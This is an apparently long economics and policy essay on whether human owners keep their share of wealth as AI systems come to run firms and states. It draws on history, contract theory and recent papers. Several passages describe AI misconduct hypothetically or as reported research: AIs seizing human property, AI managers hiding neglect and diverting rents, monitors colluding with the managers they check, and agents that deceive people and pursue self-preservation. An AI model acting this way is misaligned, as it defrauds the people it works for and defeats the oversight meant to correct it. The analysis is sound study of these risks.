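On AXRP, Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. He also expects AIs to end up controlling most property, because they would earn higher wages than humans and invest the money.

His argument partly depends on AIs becoming wealthy. If competition keeps AI wages close to the cost of running the AIs, as Davidson expects, AIs will save little and so lose little if property becomes insecure. If they instead earn enough to have a real stake in the system, the human share will fall unless humans regain the difference, for example through taxes.

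Suppose AIs seize everything humans own and a fifth of it is destroyed in the process. Other owners then lose confidence, which reduces the value of all remaining property. The table shows how large that reduction must be to leave the AIs no richer than before, assuming total wealth starts at 100 units.

| Human share before the seizure | AI wealth before | AI wealth just after | Fall in value that cancels the gain |
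|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 82 | 88% |
| 50% | 50 | 90 | 44% |
| 10% | 90 | 98 | 8% |
| 1% | 99 | 99.8 | 0.8% |

While humans own 90 percent of all wealth, seizing it would be unprofitable only if the seizure made the economy collapse. When they own 1 percent, a slight loss of confidence would be enough. The deterrent Assadi describes is therefore weakest when humans have the most to lose, and at that stage they would have to rely on AIs being unable to seize their property. But seizing a small share might also cause less alarm, so the last two rows do not show that humans would be safe.

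Salib and Goldstein would withhold some rights from AIs, including the right to copy themselves without oversight. Such a limit could slow the growth of AI-held wealth. Assadi suggests that an AI's developer could receive part of its wages, through a tax or a partial stake. This would return some of the gains to human owners but leave the AI with less property to protect.

Whether AI property rights are a good bargain depends on whether people care more about their share of wealth or about survival and comfort. Assadi's higher estimates are a 20 percent risk of catastrophe without AI property rights and a 10 percent risk with them. If a catastrophe would leave humans with nothing, and they would otherwise keep all wealth, their expected share without AI property rights is 80 percent. Suppose that with those rights, AIs keep 20 percent of the gains on human-owned capital. By the earlier formula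 for leaks, the human share then falls by a tenth each time the economy doubles. After ten doublings, or about thousandfold growth, the human share is about 35 percent, and the 10 percent risk of catastrophe lowers the expected share to about 31 percent. On these assumptions, AI property rights raise the expected human share only if AIs keep less than about 2 percent of the gains.

A person who mainly wants to survive in comfort would probably choose differently. Humans with 35 percent of an economy a thousand times larger would be 350 times as rich as when they owned everything, and their risk of extinction or enslavement would be half as high.

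## Whether states would go on protecting human owners

Most owners who have lost property on a large scale lost it to a government or an invading army. Someone with an index fund keeps her shares because courts recognise her claim, police protect it and the government chooses not to take it. If governments stopped protecting owners once machines did all the work, humans could lose their share without any AI system breaking a law.

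### Why states have needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper to which Davidson was replying, argue that states serve their people largely because they depend on them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. States have needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and staff the administration.
2. This need pushed rulers to provide schools, legal rights and the vote.
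3. AI systems take over the work, produce most of the taxable income and run much of the army, police and civil service.
4. Governments then have less reason to look after people, who can no longer put pressure on them by striking or rebelling.

States' dependence on people is well documented, but it is harder to show that this dependence produced schools and voting rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that it did. Trammell and Ho describe a related explanation, in which industry drew workers into cities and made literacy useful, so workers could organise strikes if rulers denied them representation. But new ideas, wars and foreign examples were also changing governments at the time, and historians cannot easily separate their effects.

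Full automation would by definition end the need for workers. A country could still require human soldiers and officials by law, but Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between countries to erode such laws. Human soldiers give the public a last safeguard, because a government that mistreats the population it recruits from risks a mutiny, and individual soldiers can refuse to fire. Autonomous weapons would weaken that safeguard.

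Every government so far has needed its people, so nobody has observed how a government that didn't need them would treat them. The argument that it would neglect them rests mainly on a comparison with countries that depend on oil revenue.

### How oil states treat their citizens

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and large companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. A rentier state, which lives mostly on income from a natural resource, needs its citizens' money less, so it has less reason to educate or employ them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By comparison, oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's state revenue and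 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

These countries have treated their people very differently. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept the oil money. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, claims that most people in Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

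Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people for long, because a government with AI surveillance and cheap drones could detect and defeat most revolts. They also note that AI, unlike oil, does not run out, so an AI state would never have to prepare for a time when it needed its people again.

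Norway is their main example of a country that escaped the problem. It was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Today's rich democracies might therefore do better than most oil states. But oil replaced only part of Norway's tax revenue, and the country still needed human workers, officials and soldiers, so it did not face the full change that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

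This evidence concerns welfare and democracy, and it bears only indirectly on legal ownership of shares. A government that depends on taxes from data centres needs the data centres to keep running, but it does not need the dividends to go to any particular person. One practical reason to leave shareholders alone is that seizing their property would deter new investors. This is a strong reason while companies need people's savings, but it becomes weak once companies or the government can fund all new investment from profits.

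### The comparison with pensioners

Some people expect AI systems to support humans much as workers now support pensioners. An American with a six-figure salary pays roughly a fifth of it to support old people, most of them strangers and some of them millionaires. She pays whether or not she cares about them, because breaking the law or leaving the country would be worse for her. If the tax rate were 99 percent, she might well leave. AI systems might support human owners for the same reason, provided the burden stayed moderate.

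Trammell and Ho note that essentially every developed country supports large groups whose labour has little market value, including destitute, disabled and especially elderly people. They think this could continue indefinitely. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others' taxes pay for the courts that punish him, and each of them expects the same treatment if he cheats. But Trammell and Ho understand why people might want a stronger guarantee than the continued cooperation of the wealthy.

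Pensioners are safer than this comparison implies, because they vote and belong to families of workers. If the state stopped paying them, many of their children would have to support them directly. Workers also expect to grow old themselves. AI systems would have no human parents to support and no human old age to prepare for. Humans might still hold all the votes, whereas pensioners today hold only some, but those votes would protect them only if a government that needed nothing from its voters still obeyed election results.

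Foreign aid is a rough test of what people receive without votes or family ties. Rich countries give well under 1 percent of their national income to people in poor ones. Foreigners who own property do much better. They own trillions of dollars' worth of American shares and cannot vote in American elections, yet American courts protect their claims. The United States benefits from foreign investment and wants other countries to respect American property in return. States would have similar motives to protect human owners only while those owners had something to offer.

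The payments would also be much larger. If humans owned 90 percent of the capital in a fully automated economy, about 90 percent of all income would go to people who did no work, whereas the American worker gives up a fifth of her pay. Her example shows that a society can support many retired people, but it is a weak precedent for owners who receive nearly all the income.

### What shareholders lost in the twentieth century

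Estimates of how well shares hold their value usually come from the United States, which had no revolution or invasion in the twentieth century. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share prices from 39 markets, including some that had closed and some with records from the 1920s. They adjusted prices for inflation and left out dividends. Between 1921 and 1996, American share prices rose by 4.3 percent a year, the highest rate of any country in the study. The median for the other countries was 0.8 percent. Over 75 years, an investment would grow nearly 24-fold at the American rate and less than twofold at the median rate. Wars, depressions and inflation account for part of this gap, so it does not measure how much owners lost to confiscation.

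*A Century of Global Stock Markets* (NBER, 1997), an earlier version of the study, estimated how much the interruptions reduced returns. A world index that counted each market only since its last interruption returned 5.35 percent a year between 1921 and 1995. An index that included the earlier years, and assumed that failed markets lost half their value, returned 4.74 percent. After 75 years, an investor earning the lower rate would have about 35 percent less than one earning the higher rate.

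The published study assumed that shareholders lost 75 percent when a market disappeared permanently. Białkowski and Ronn (2014), in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, think it should have assumed a total loss. The communist revolutions in Russia and China completely ended the rights of both domestic and foreign shareholders. The St Petersburg exchange reopened in 1917 and closed two months later, according to the data company Global Financial Data. Shanghai's exchange stopped trading in 1949, and its successor opened in December 1990. Eastern Europe's communist governments also took over companies without compensating investors, according to Global Financial Data's *Four Centuries of Financial Markets*.

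*Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) has continuous records for 21 countries since 1900. Adding Russia and China gives two total losses among 23 countries in 126 years, or about 0.07 percent per country per year. Also adding Poland, Hungary and Romania gives five among 26, or about 0.15 percent. These estimates are rough, and the true rate could be higher because researchers are more likely to have good records for markets that survived.

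The count also treats each country as a single owner, although a market can survive while some of its shareholders lose everything. German shares kept some value through the Nazi period, but the government robbed Jewish shareholders. Białkowski and Ronn would record a total loss for Germany in 1933, Austria in 1938 and France in 1940, because a regime that strips some people of their rights can do the same to others. This is accurate for investors who lost their shares but overstates the losses of those who kept them. Investment Officer describes Russia in 2022 as a total loss, which was true for foreign investors, but Russians could soon trade again in Moscow. Human owners could also lose their holdings while companies continued to thrive, if the government stopped recognising the owners' claims.

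These losses limit how much Kulveit and colleagues' argument can explain. The communist governments of Russia and China depended heavily on workers and soldiers, but they still took shareholders' property, partly in the workers' name. Being useful to the state protected people as workers, and under full automation nobody would have that protection.

### How Japan ended the samurai's stipends

Japan's samurai were closer to the position human owners might face, because the state stopped needing their services while they still had a claim on its income. Under the shoguns, who governed Japan until 1867, samurai families received hereditary stipends, mostly in rice, in return for service. The new government could not easily afford these stipends. By 1876 they took about a third of its revenue, according to Nakamura's *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan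 (2)*.

The stipends shrank in stages. By 1871, reforms in the old feudal domains had already cut them by 38 percent. TheCollector's *Why Did Japan Abolish the Samurai Class During the Meiji Restoration?* describes how a law of January 1873 ended the samurai's monopoly on fighting by making men of every class liable for military service. That December, the government offered people with smaller stipends a lump sum to give them up. The National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend (25Yen)* explains that half the sum came in cash and half in government certificates. In 1875 the government began to pay the remaining stipends in money instead of rice, and in 1876 it forced all the remaining recipients to accept bonds instead.

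About 313,000 people received these bonds. Most were lower-ranking samurai, whose interest came to between 88 and 98 percent of what they had received just before. Earlier cuts had been so deep that their average bond still paid only about 8 sen a day, while a labourer earned 24. Nakamura estimates that the samurai and lords together kept about 42 percent of their 1869 stipend income, or 35 percent after allowing for higher prices in 1878. Inflation after a failed samurai rebellion in 1877 then reduced the market value of the bonds.

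The former lords did much better. They had something to bargain with when the new government was weak, and reforms before 1876 treated them generously in exchange for giving up their domains. They lost more than half of their remaining stipends in 1876, but the 519 people with the largest stipends, most of them former lords, received bonds averaging about 60,000 yen each, and the richest of them stayed among the wealthiest people in Japan.

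Japan's cuts to samurai stipends began before conscription, so the samurai's declining military value cannot fully explain them. The government was also short of money, while the government of a rapidly growing AI economy might not be. But owners with a constant share would receive more as the economy grew, so a government would have more to gain by taking their property.

### Losing wealth without losing title

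Governments can take property by seizing it or through taxes, inflation or dilution. Suppose a woman directly owns 10 of a company's 1,000 shares, which give her 1 percent of its dividends and votes. If the government seizes 5 of her shares, she loses half her dividends and half her votes.

A 50 percent tax on dividends would halve the income she can spend but leave her with all 10 votes. Like a tax on wealth, it could lower the human share, depending on whether the money went to people who saved it.

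Inflation mainly hurts people who are owed a fixed amount of money. The samurai became much more exposed to it when the government replaced their rice stipends with money. If prices double, the interest on a government bond buys half as much, whereas a company can raise its prices. But shares protect their owners only partly. In most bouts of high inflation or hyperinflation, they lost more than 75 percent of their real value, according to Global Financial Data's *GFD Guide to Total Returns*.

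Dilution reduces an owner's voting power as well as her income. If the government makes the company issue 1,000 new shares and give them to a state agency for free, the woman still has her 10 shares, but out of a total of 2,000 instead of 1,000. She loses half of her dividends and half of her voting power. A law that only forbade seizure would not protect her, because nobody has taken her shares.

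### How a small yearly risk adds up

Even a low risk of losing everything matters to someone who hopes to keep her share indefinitely. If p is the chance of losing an asset in any one year, the chance of still having it after t years is:

(1 − p)^t

An asset with a 1 percent risk of being lost each year has about a 37 percent chance of surviving a century. The first two rows of the table use the rough historical rates for whole countries.

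| Yearly risk of total loss | Chance of surviving 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 99% | 93% | 50% |
| 0.15% | 99% | 86% | 22% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0% |

In a rapidly growing economy, an asset's chance of surviving depends on whether the risk of losing it builds up with the years that pass or with how much the economy changes. At today's pace, the economy takes about 150 years to grow a thousandfold, and an asset with a yearly risk of 1 percent has a 22 percent chance of surviving that long. If the economy doubled every month, the same growth would take ten months, and an asset with the same yearly risk would have a 99 percent chance of surviving.

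But the risk might rise with the speed of change. A risk of one percent a year is about 14 percent for each fifteen-year doubling. If every doubling carried that 14 percent risk however quickly it happened, the owner's chance of surviving the thousandfold expansion would again be 22 percent, even if monthly doublings shortened the expansion from 150 years to less than one.

History gives some support to both possibilities. Total losses have clustered around wars and revolutions, which come at irregular intervals. Dimson and colleagues find that their measure of geopolitical threats does not predict share returns over the next month or year. But the two world wars and the oil shock of 1973–74 led to three of the six worst episodes for large global equity markets since 1900. Political crises might develop about as fast as they do now if humans still ran governments and armies, but if AI systems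 ran them, a country might go through several changes of regime between two elections.

As in Caplan's calculation about ems, an owner could hope to keep her property forever only if the risk of losing it faded. If that risk were 14 percent during the economy's first doubling and halved with each later one, she would have about a 75 percent chance of keeping it however long the economy kept growing. Most of the risk would then fall in the years when machines replaced workers and soldiers.

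### What spreading assets across countries can do

An owner could divide her money equally among 20 countries, each with an independent 1 percent yearly risk of total loss. After a century, the chance that she had lost everything would be only about 1 in 9,000, but on average she would have lost 63 percent of her original holdings. Spreading the money turns a small chance of ruin each year into a fairly steady loss of about 1 percent a year. If AI-held wealth escaped that loss, the human share would shrink as if only humans paid an adviser's fee of 1 percent a year.

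Spreading assets across countries would have helped in 1917. Russia made up no more than about 9 percent of the world stock market in 1900, according to MoneyWeek's *Why optimistic investors will triumph over doom and gloom*. An investor who held every market in those proportions would have lost at most that fraction when the Russian market disappeared. Few investors could have done this, because most had little access to foreign markets. Today it is much easier, but American companies make up about 62 percent of the world market's value, by Dimson and colleagues' figures, so a global index fund depends heavily on the laws of one country.

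Spreading assets across countries also helps less when their governments turn against owners at the same time. An investor who divided her money among Poland, Hungary and Romania in 1938 would have lost all three holdings within about a decade, as the Soviet Union extended its control over Eastern Europe. Full automation could also affect many countries at once, because it would reduce every government's need for its people. Competition for investment might lead some countries to protect owners, but owners cannot easily move a data centre if the government later stops protecting them.

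Foreign owners also have fewer ways to defend themselves. Someone who owns shares in 20 countries can usually vote in only one of them, so most of her wealth would depend on governments she could not help remove. During the Second World War, governments on both sides took control of property belonging to citizens of enemy countries.

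## How much of the return managers would keep

Even if nobody disputes that the woman with the index fund owns her shares, she could receive little from them. The managers of the companies she partly owns influence how much of the profit goes to shareholders and how much goes to their own pay and projects. The premise of payment concerns only her cash-flow rights, so it holds if the gains on her capital reach her as dividends or a higher share price, regardless of who decides what the companies produce.

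Economists call her situation a principal-agent problem. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) describe a relationship in which a principal hires an agent to do a job and leaves some of the decisions to the agent. The agent may have different goals from the principal, and can pursue them because the principal does not see everything.

Sometimes the agent has hidden information. Suppose a manager knows that a data centre will cost $80 million, while the owner knows only that the cost is equally likely to be $80 million or $100 million. If the owner wants it built in either case, she has to offer $100 million, and the manager keeps $20 million if the cost is $80 million. In other cases the agent's action is hidden. If the data centre breaks down, the owner may not know whether the manager neglected the design or had bad luck.

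Jensen and Meckling divide the resulting agency costs into three parts:

- Monitoring is what the principal spends on watching and restricting the agent, for example through audits and budget limits.
- Bonding is what the agent spends on guaranteeing good conduct, for example by agreeing to outside audits.
- Residual loss is the value that disappears because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would serve the principal best.

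If a company spends $2 million on monitoring and $1 million on bonding, and poor decisions still cost it $5 million, its agency costs are $8 million. The manager may receive none of this, since some is paid to auditors and a foolish investment may benefit nobody. The part that could add to AI-held wealth is the agency rent, which is whatever the manager receives beyond the minimum needed to get the work done.

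A founder who owns all of a company loses a dollar for every company dollar she spends on a nicer office. Once she has sold 5 percent of the shares, the same dollar costs her only 95 cents, so she has a slightly stronger reason to spend it. Jensen and Meckling think the greater danger is that she stops trying to find profitable new ventures. An AI manager with no shares would lose nothing by diverting a dollar unless somebody noticed.

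Investors who expect managers to keep part of the return pay less for the shares, and Jensen and Meckling prove that the founder then bears the whole expected loss. A saver who buys at the lower price can still earn a normal return. The lower price does not protect humans as a group, because if they own everything when AI managers take over, their assets lose value. It also compensates buyers only for the losses they foresee.

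### A contract in which the manager earns a rent

The following contract adapts a model from Biais and Landier (2018), *Endogenous agency problems and the dynamics of rents*. An owner hires an AI manager for a project that earns $110 million if the manager checks it carefully. Checking uses $10 million of computing power that the manager could otherwise use for itself, which leaves a gain of $100 million to divide. If the manager skips the checks, the project has a 50 percent chance of earning nothing. The owner sees the result but not whether the manager checked. She can refuse to pay after a failure but cannot fine the manager.

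Suppose she offers $15 million for success. The manager gains $5 million if it does the checks, and an average of $7.5 million if it skips them and hopes for the best, so it skips them. Only at $20 million does checking pay as well as skipping. The manager then receives $10 million more than the work costs, and this is its rent. In general:

payment = cost of the work ÷ chance that neglect comes to light

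The manager would earn this rent even if many others could do the job. If a rival offered to do it for $15 million, the owner would be unwise to accept, because at that pay the rival would skip the checks too. The rent would disappear if the manager could put down a $10 million deposit and forfeit it after a failure, but an AI system that owns nothing cannot do this.

A longer relationship also reduces the rent as a share of the gains. Suppose the manager handles ten such projects in a row, loses its position after any failure and cares as much about later payments as earlier ones. The owner can then pay $10 million for each of the first nine projects and $20 million for the last. The total rent is still $10 million, but the gains are now $1 billion. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) applies similar reasoning to personal AI assistants, treating memory, reputation and continued identity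 as things an assistant could lose by behaving badly.

The table shows how the rent depends on the chance that neglect is discovered. The last column assumes that managers take the same fraction of all gains on human-owned capital, save it and earn the full return on it.

| Chance that neglect comes to light | Payment | Manager's rent | Part of their original share that owners keep after ten doublings |
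|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 million | 0 | 100% |
| 90% | $11.1 million | $1.1 million | 95% |
| 50% | $20 million | $10 million | 60% |
| 25% | $40 million | $30 million | 20% |

With a rent of 10 percent, each doubling of the economy multiplies the human owners' share by 0.95. If the owners begin with 1,000 units, which is all the capital there is, then after ten doublings they have about 613,000 units and their managers have about 411,000. If the managers had wasted their rent instead of saving it, the owners would still have 613,000 units, but that would be all the capital, so their share would still be 100 percent.

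### Whether more capable managers would take more

Christiano has described a future in which AI systems become very good at pursuing whatever people can measure, such as reported profit, and much worse at giving people what they want. In this future, advisers manipulate investors into believing that their money has had an effect, and some AI systems seek influence for its own sake and eventually stop answering to humans.

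Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that the large economics literature on agency gives no support for such a disaster. He finds it plausible that if people get twice as much done through agents, the agents' rents also roughly double, which still leaves the principals richer. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when actions are hidden, results are noisy, agents are hard to replace or agents can easily coordinate, but they have not found that smarter agents make these problems worse, other things equal. Their models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, and still tend to produce modest rents. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse by choosing more capable advisers.

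Christiano objected that these models assume the principal is perfectly rational too. A principal who cannot understand what her agent is doing is in much the same position as one who lacks information, even if she has every document. He thought the young monarch would suffer when the neighbouring king also got cleverer advisers, because competition between the kingdoms would become too complicated for the child, who would have to hand over more and more decisions.

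The contract above can support either of them. A cleverer manager might disguise half of its failures, which would cut the chance of exposure from 50 to 25 percent and triple its rent. But if it also made the project earn ten times as much for the same cost, the tripled rent would be less than 3 percent of the gain. Managers take a larger fraction only if their ability to hide failures grows faster than the value of what they produce.

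Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the dispute and searched extensively for models that would settle it. They also spoke with contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that such models are rare because the questions economists usually ask don't require them. Hanson maintained that such models exist and don't show huge rents, but a reader who asked him for references and searched the five reviews he had cited found none. Recent work often keeps the older assumption. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), for instance, the principal knows how the world works and the agent has a mistaken picture of it.

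Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent can take. The economist Daniel Garrett pointed out to Carlier and Davidson that a principal who overlooks a harmful action may pay the agent to take it. For example, an owner who rewards a manager for high dividends may not realise that the manager can fund them by skipping maintenance that will be needed years later. Economists seldom study such cases because the result follows so directly from assuming that the principal has overlooked an action.

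Finally, the models usually assume that courts enforce contracts. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that Hanson's conclusion depends entirely on institutions or rivals being able to stop AI systems from abusing their position. Carlier and Davidson thought that if contracts with AI systems could not be enforced, people would quickly notice and stop using the systems. That is harder to believe under full automation, because owners who dismissed all their AI managers would have nobody able to run the companies.

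Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether he expected unusually high rents, and he said no. He said ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems rich, and humans would still be better off in absolute terms unless a conflict followed. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer but reduces their relative influence. He worried about the fraction of influence over the future that humans would hold.

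Hanson's assumption that rents grow in proportion to activity gives the same result. It means managers take a constant percentage of all gains, and if they take 10 percent, the owners end up 613 times as rich but with 60 percent of their original share. So the literature could be right that rents are modest, but that would not support the premise that humans keep a constant share.

### What managers take today

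Nobody can observe managers' rents directly, because their pay also compensates them for their work. Total executive pay gives a rough upper limit on the rents that executives take as pay. In *The Growth of Executive Pay* (2005), Bebchuk and Grinstein found that American public companies paid their five highest-paid executives about 5 percent of total earnings in 1993–1995 and about 10 percent in 2001–2003.

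Investors in funds bear a further cost. French (2008), in *The Cost of Active Investing*, compared what investors spent on fees and trading in the American stock market with what they would have spent if everyone had invested passively. Between 1980 and 2006, the difference averaged 0.67 percent of the market's value each year. In a year when shares return 6.7 percent, that is a tenth of the gain. The woman with the index fund avoids most of this cost, but she still bears the cost of the companies' managers.

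Some of what managers take never appears as pay. Dyck and Zingales (2004), in *Private Benefits of Control*, estimated the value of such benefits from 393 sales of controlling stakes in 39 countries. A buyer who pays more per share for control than the market price presumably expects benefits that other shareholders will not receive. This premium averaged 14 percent of the value of a company's equity, but was about 1 percent in the United States and 65 percent in Brazil. It tended to be lower where more people read newspapers and where companies complied better with tax law.

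Biais and Landier looked for signs that complicated work brings larger rents. In pay data from American firms between 2010 and 2016, they found that average pay rose more in industries where executives took on more functions, or where annual reports mentioned "complexity" more often. Pay also rose more in industries with low turnover. They do not claim that complexity caused the increases, and more complicated jobs may require more skill.

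These figures make 10 percent a reasonable rent to test, but they cannot predict what AI managers would take. The people who receive the money today are human, so it does not reduce the human share, and they are about as capable as the directors and auditors who watch them. The gap between Brazil and the United States is perhaps the most useful finding for an AI economy, because differences in ability cannot explain a 65-fold gap. It suggests that what managers take depends heavily on who is watching and what happens when they are caught.

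### Competition among AI managers

Owners could make AI managers compete. Jensen and Meckling expect agency costs to be low when a manager needs little knowledge specific to the firm, is easy for owners to evaluate and is cheap to replace. An AI system that anyone can copy seems to meet the last condition very well. Owners could also lower the payment in the formula by choosing the manager with the least to gain from neglect.

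Competition between companies does less to limit what managers keep. Jensen and Meckling point out that a firm with high agency costs can survive as long as its competitors' costs are no lower. If every company used similar AI managers with similar habits, none would lose business to a rival with more honest managers. Copies of one system might also coordinate easily, which Hanson lists among the conditions that make agency problems worse.

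An owner's best alternative also limits what managers can take. In Biais and Landier's model, managers must leave investors enough to make delegation worthwhile, so managers' rents can rise when investors would do badly alone. Suppose an AI manager can earn 30 percent a year and an investor without one can earn 5 percent. If AI managers did not compete, they could keep up to five-sixths of the return before she would do better without them. An index fund would not let her avoid AI managers if they ran all the companies in it.

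### Managers that want what owners want

If an AI manager wanted only to serve its owners, it would have no reason to skip the checks, so it would not need a rent and incentive pay would achieve nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the view that artificial agents have no interests of their own, so they lack the usual reason managers have to enrich themselves.

Even on this view, owners can still lose in two ways. Nobody can specify an owner's objective completely, so an AI system told to resolve customer complaints quickly may close them without resolving them. It may also act on information that the owner never sees and would have rejected, such as a claim on a seller's website. These losses leave humans poorer than they could be, but they do not give AI systems wealth of their own.

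Other researchers doubt that AI systems will remain free of goals. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites recent evidence that agents built on language models acquire aims such as self-preservation and will deceive people to pursue them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares the reward developers use in training to an incomplete contract. Training may produce a system that pursues a goal very effectively, but the developer cannot be sure what that goal is.

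An AI system that is loyal to its user may also be loyal to somebody else. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an AI agent may serve alongside those of its user. If an AI manager steered contracts towards its developer, the woman with the index fund would lose money to the developer's shareholders. The human share would not change as long as those shareholders were human.

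### AI monitors and who watches them

Owners who cannot trust a manager can hire another AI system to check its work. In the contract above, a monitor that raised the chance of exposing neglect from 50 to 90 percent would cut the rent from $10 million to $1.1 million. The monitor would be worth hiring at any price below the $8.9 million saved.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) studies a small version of this problem, in which a customer pays for work by an AI model and the provider chooses which model to use. If the customer can afford an inspection that reveals the choice, the provider cannot gain by substituting a cheaper model. In the experiments, the provider's gain fell steadily as the customer used more tests. Sometimes both sides benefited, because the customer was willing to pay for the most capable model only when inspection was possible. The customer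 knows in advance how each model tends to score on the tests, whereas an owner may have no such knowledge about a manager doing something new.

The monitor is also an agent, so it may skip its checks, or the manager may offer it a share of the takings to stay silent. The owner could promise the monitor whatever payment the manager forfeits, so that a manager with no other money could not outbid the owner. But the monitor would then profit from false accusations, and the owner would need someone to check those. Jensen and Meckling observe that agency costs arise at every level of an organisation, since managers cannot perfectly control the people below them.

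Adding layers of monitors need not be very expensive. If the first monitor costs $1 million and each further one costs a tenth as much as the last, an endless chain would cost about $1.1 million. The harder problem is that the monitors may fail together. Three monitors that each miss a tenth of all thefts, independently, would jointly miss only one theft in a thousand. If they were copies of the same model with the same blind spot, they could still miss a tenth. They might also act on an interest they share with the manager.

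Human organisations have never fully solved this regress, but they limit it by dividing up the work. Fama and Jensen (1983) argue that large companies, mutual funds and charities survive partly because they separate the people who propose and carry out decisions from those who approve and monitor them. Owners of AI-run companies could do the same by using systems from different developers for the two jobs. They could also withhold access to money, computing power or outside networks until a monitor approves a plan. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) notes that such controls are especially natural for AI agents, although companies use them with people too.

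The chain has to end with a person or with a system that people trust without checking. Human attention does not grow with the economy. If people can review one decision in a thousand today, and the number of decisions grows a thousandfold, they can review one in a million. If owners relied only on these occasional checks, the earlier formula would require a payment a million times the cost of the work, so they would have to rely on AI monitors for nearly all of the evidence. Even with accurate evidence, owners could recover their money only if they could dismiss the manager, win a lawsuit or sell their shares to someone who could.

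## Whether shareholders could enforce their rights against more capable managers

Managers could pay shareholders all the money they are owed and still ignore them on everything else. Imagine a chemical company whose engineers, accountants and lawyers are all AI systems. It pays generous dividends, but most of its shareholders think one of its plants is dangerous and want it closed. Under the premise of command, the plant should close, but five steps have to work before it does.

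| Step | Who must understand the matter | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the facts | Shareholders, or people who study the company for them | AI staff, by reporting truthfully |
| Voting | Whoever casts the votes | Directors who lose their seats, by leaving |
| The board's instruction | Directors | AI managers |
| Execution | AI managers | AI staff who run the plant |
| A court order, if they refuse | A judge | Police, banks and power companies |

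Managers who want to keep the plant open need to block only one step. If each of the five steps works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the shareholders get their way about 77 percent of the time. In practice, the steps affect one another. Managers who expect to lose in court will usually obey the board, so the right to sue protects owners even when nobody uses it. But if one AI system writes the safety report, advises the directors and argues the company's case, a single fault in that system could break several steps at once.

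### What owners can find out

The last of Millidge's five explanations for the decline of the aristocracy applies to shareholders in general. Managers think about one company all day, while an index investor owns shares in thousands and has little reason to study any of them. Outsiders also find it hard to understand a company's inner workings, because much depends on particular people and habits. Millidge concludes that investors can usually prevent only the worst abuses.

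He expects AI managers to widen this gap because they would think faster, know more and coordinate better than shareholders, often in new industries that people barely understood. Humans might then own most of the economy on paper while AI systems made the decisions, and the last chance to recover control could pass long before humans lost their majority of the wealth. Something similar happened in Japan, where shoguns governed for most of seven centuries while emperors kept the throne.

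Millidge does not measure how much control investors have today. How much they need to know depends on the decision. If a chemical plant leaks, investors can find out without understanding the chemistry, because instruments outside the fence can detect the leak and neighbours may fall ill. If the danger lies in a new type of reactor that has never failed, investors may have only the opinion of AI engineers to go on.

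### Votes that nobody has much reason to use

The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described the separation of ownership from control in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They examined the 200 largest American companies outside banking and concluded that managers controlled 44 percent of them, which held 58 percent of the group's wealth. In the companies that managers controlled, no shareholder owned enough to choose the board, and the many small owners did not act together.

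Fund companies have since gathered many of the scattered votes. Bebchuk and Hirst (2019), in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, report that index funds own more than a fifth of American public companies. They argue that fund managers have strong incentives to spend too little on stewardship, which means monitoring companies, voting and talking to company managers.

This is because a fund company's fee rises very little when its holdings gain value. Suppose it manages a $1 billion stake in the chemical company for 0.05 percent a year. If it spent $1 million studying the company and pressing for changes that raised the value of the stake by 1 percent, its investors would gain $10 million, but its own fee would rise by only $5,000 a year. Rival funds with shares in the same company would also benefit, without paying for the study.

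Bebchuk, Cohen and Hirst (2017) add that fund managers have incentives to side too often with company managers, and that both problems are worst at index funds. Activist hedge funds, which buy large stakes and press for changes, do better. If such a fund kept a fifth of the same $10 million gain, it would earn $2 million. But activists mostly want a higher share price, so they would take up the shareholders' complaint only if closing the plant made the company more valuable.

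If an AI adviser could do the $1 million study for $1,000, the index fund company would make money by ordering it. But it might still avoid a quarrel with the managers, particularly if it hoped to run their company's pension plan.

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the board runs the business. If shareholders pass a resolution to close a plant, it is usually only advice to the board. Their strongest power is to elect directors who will close the plant.

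### Shares that cannot outvote the founders

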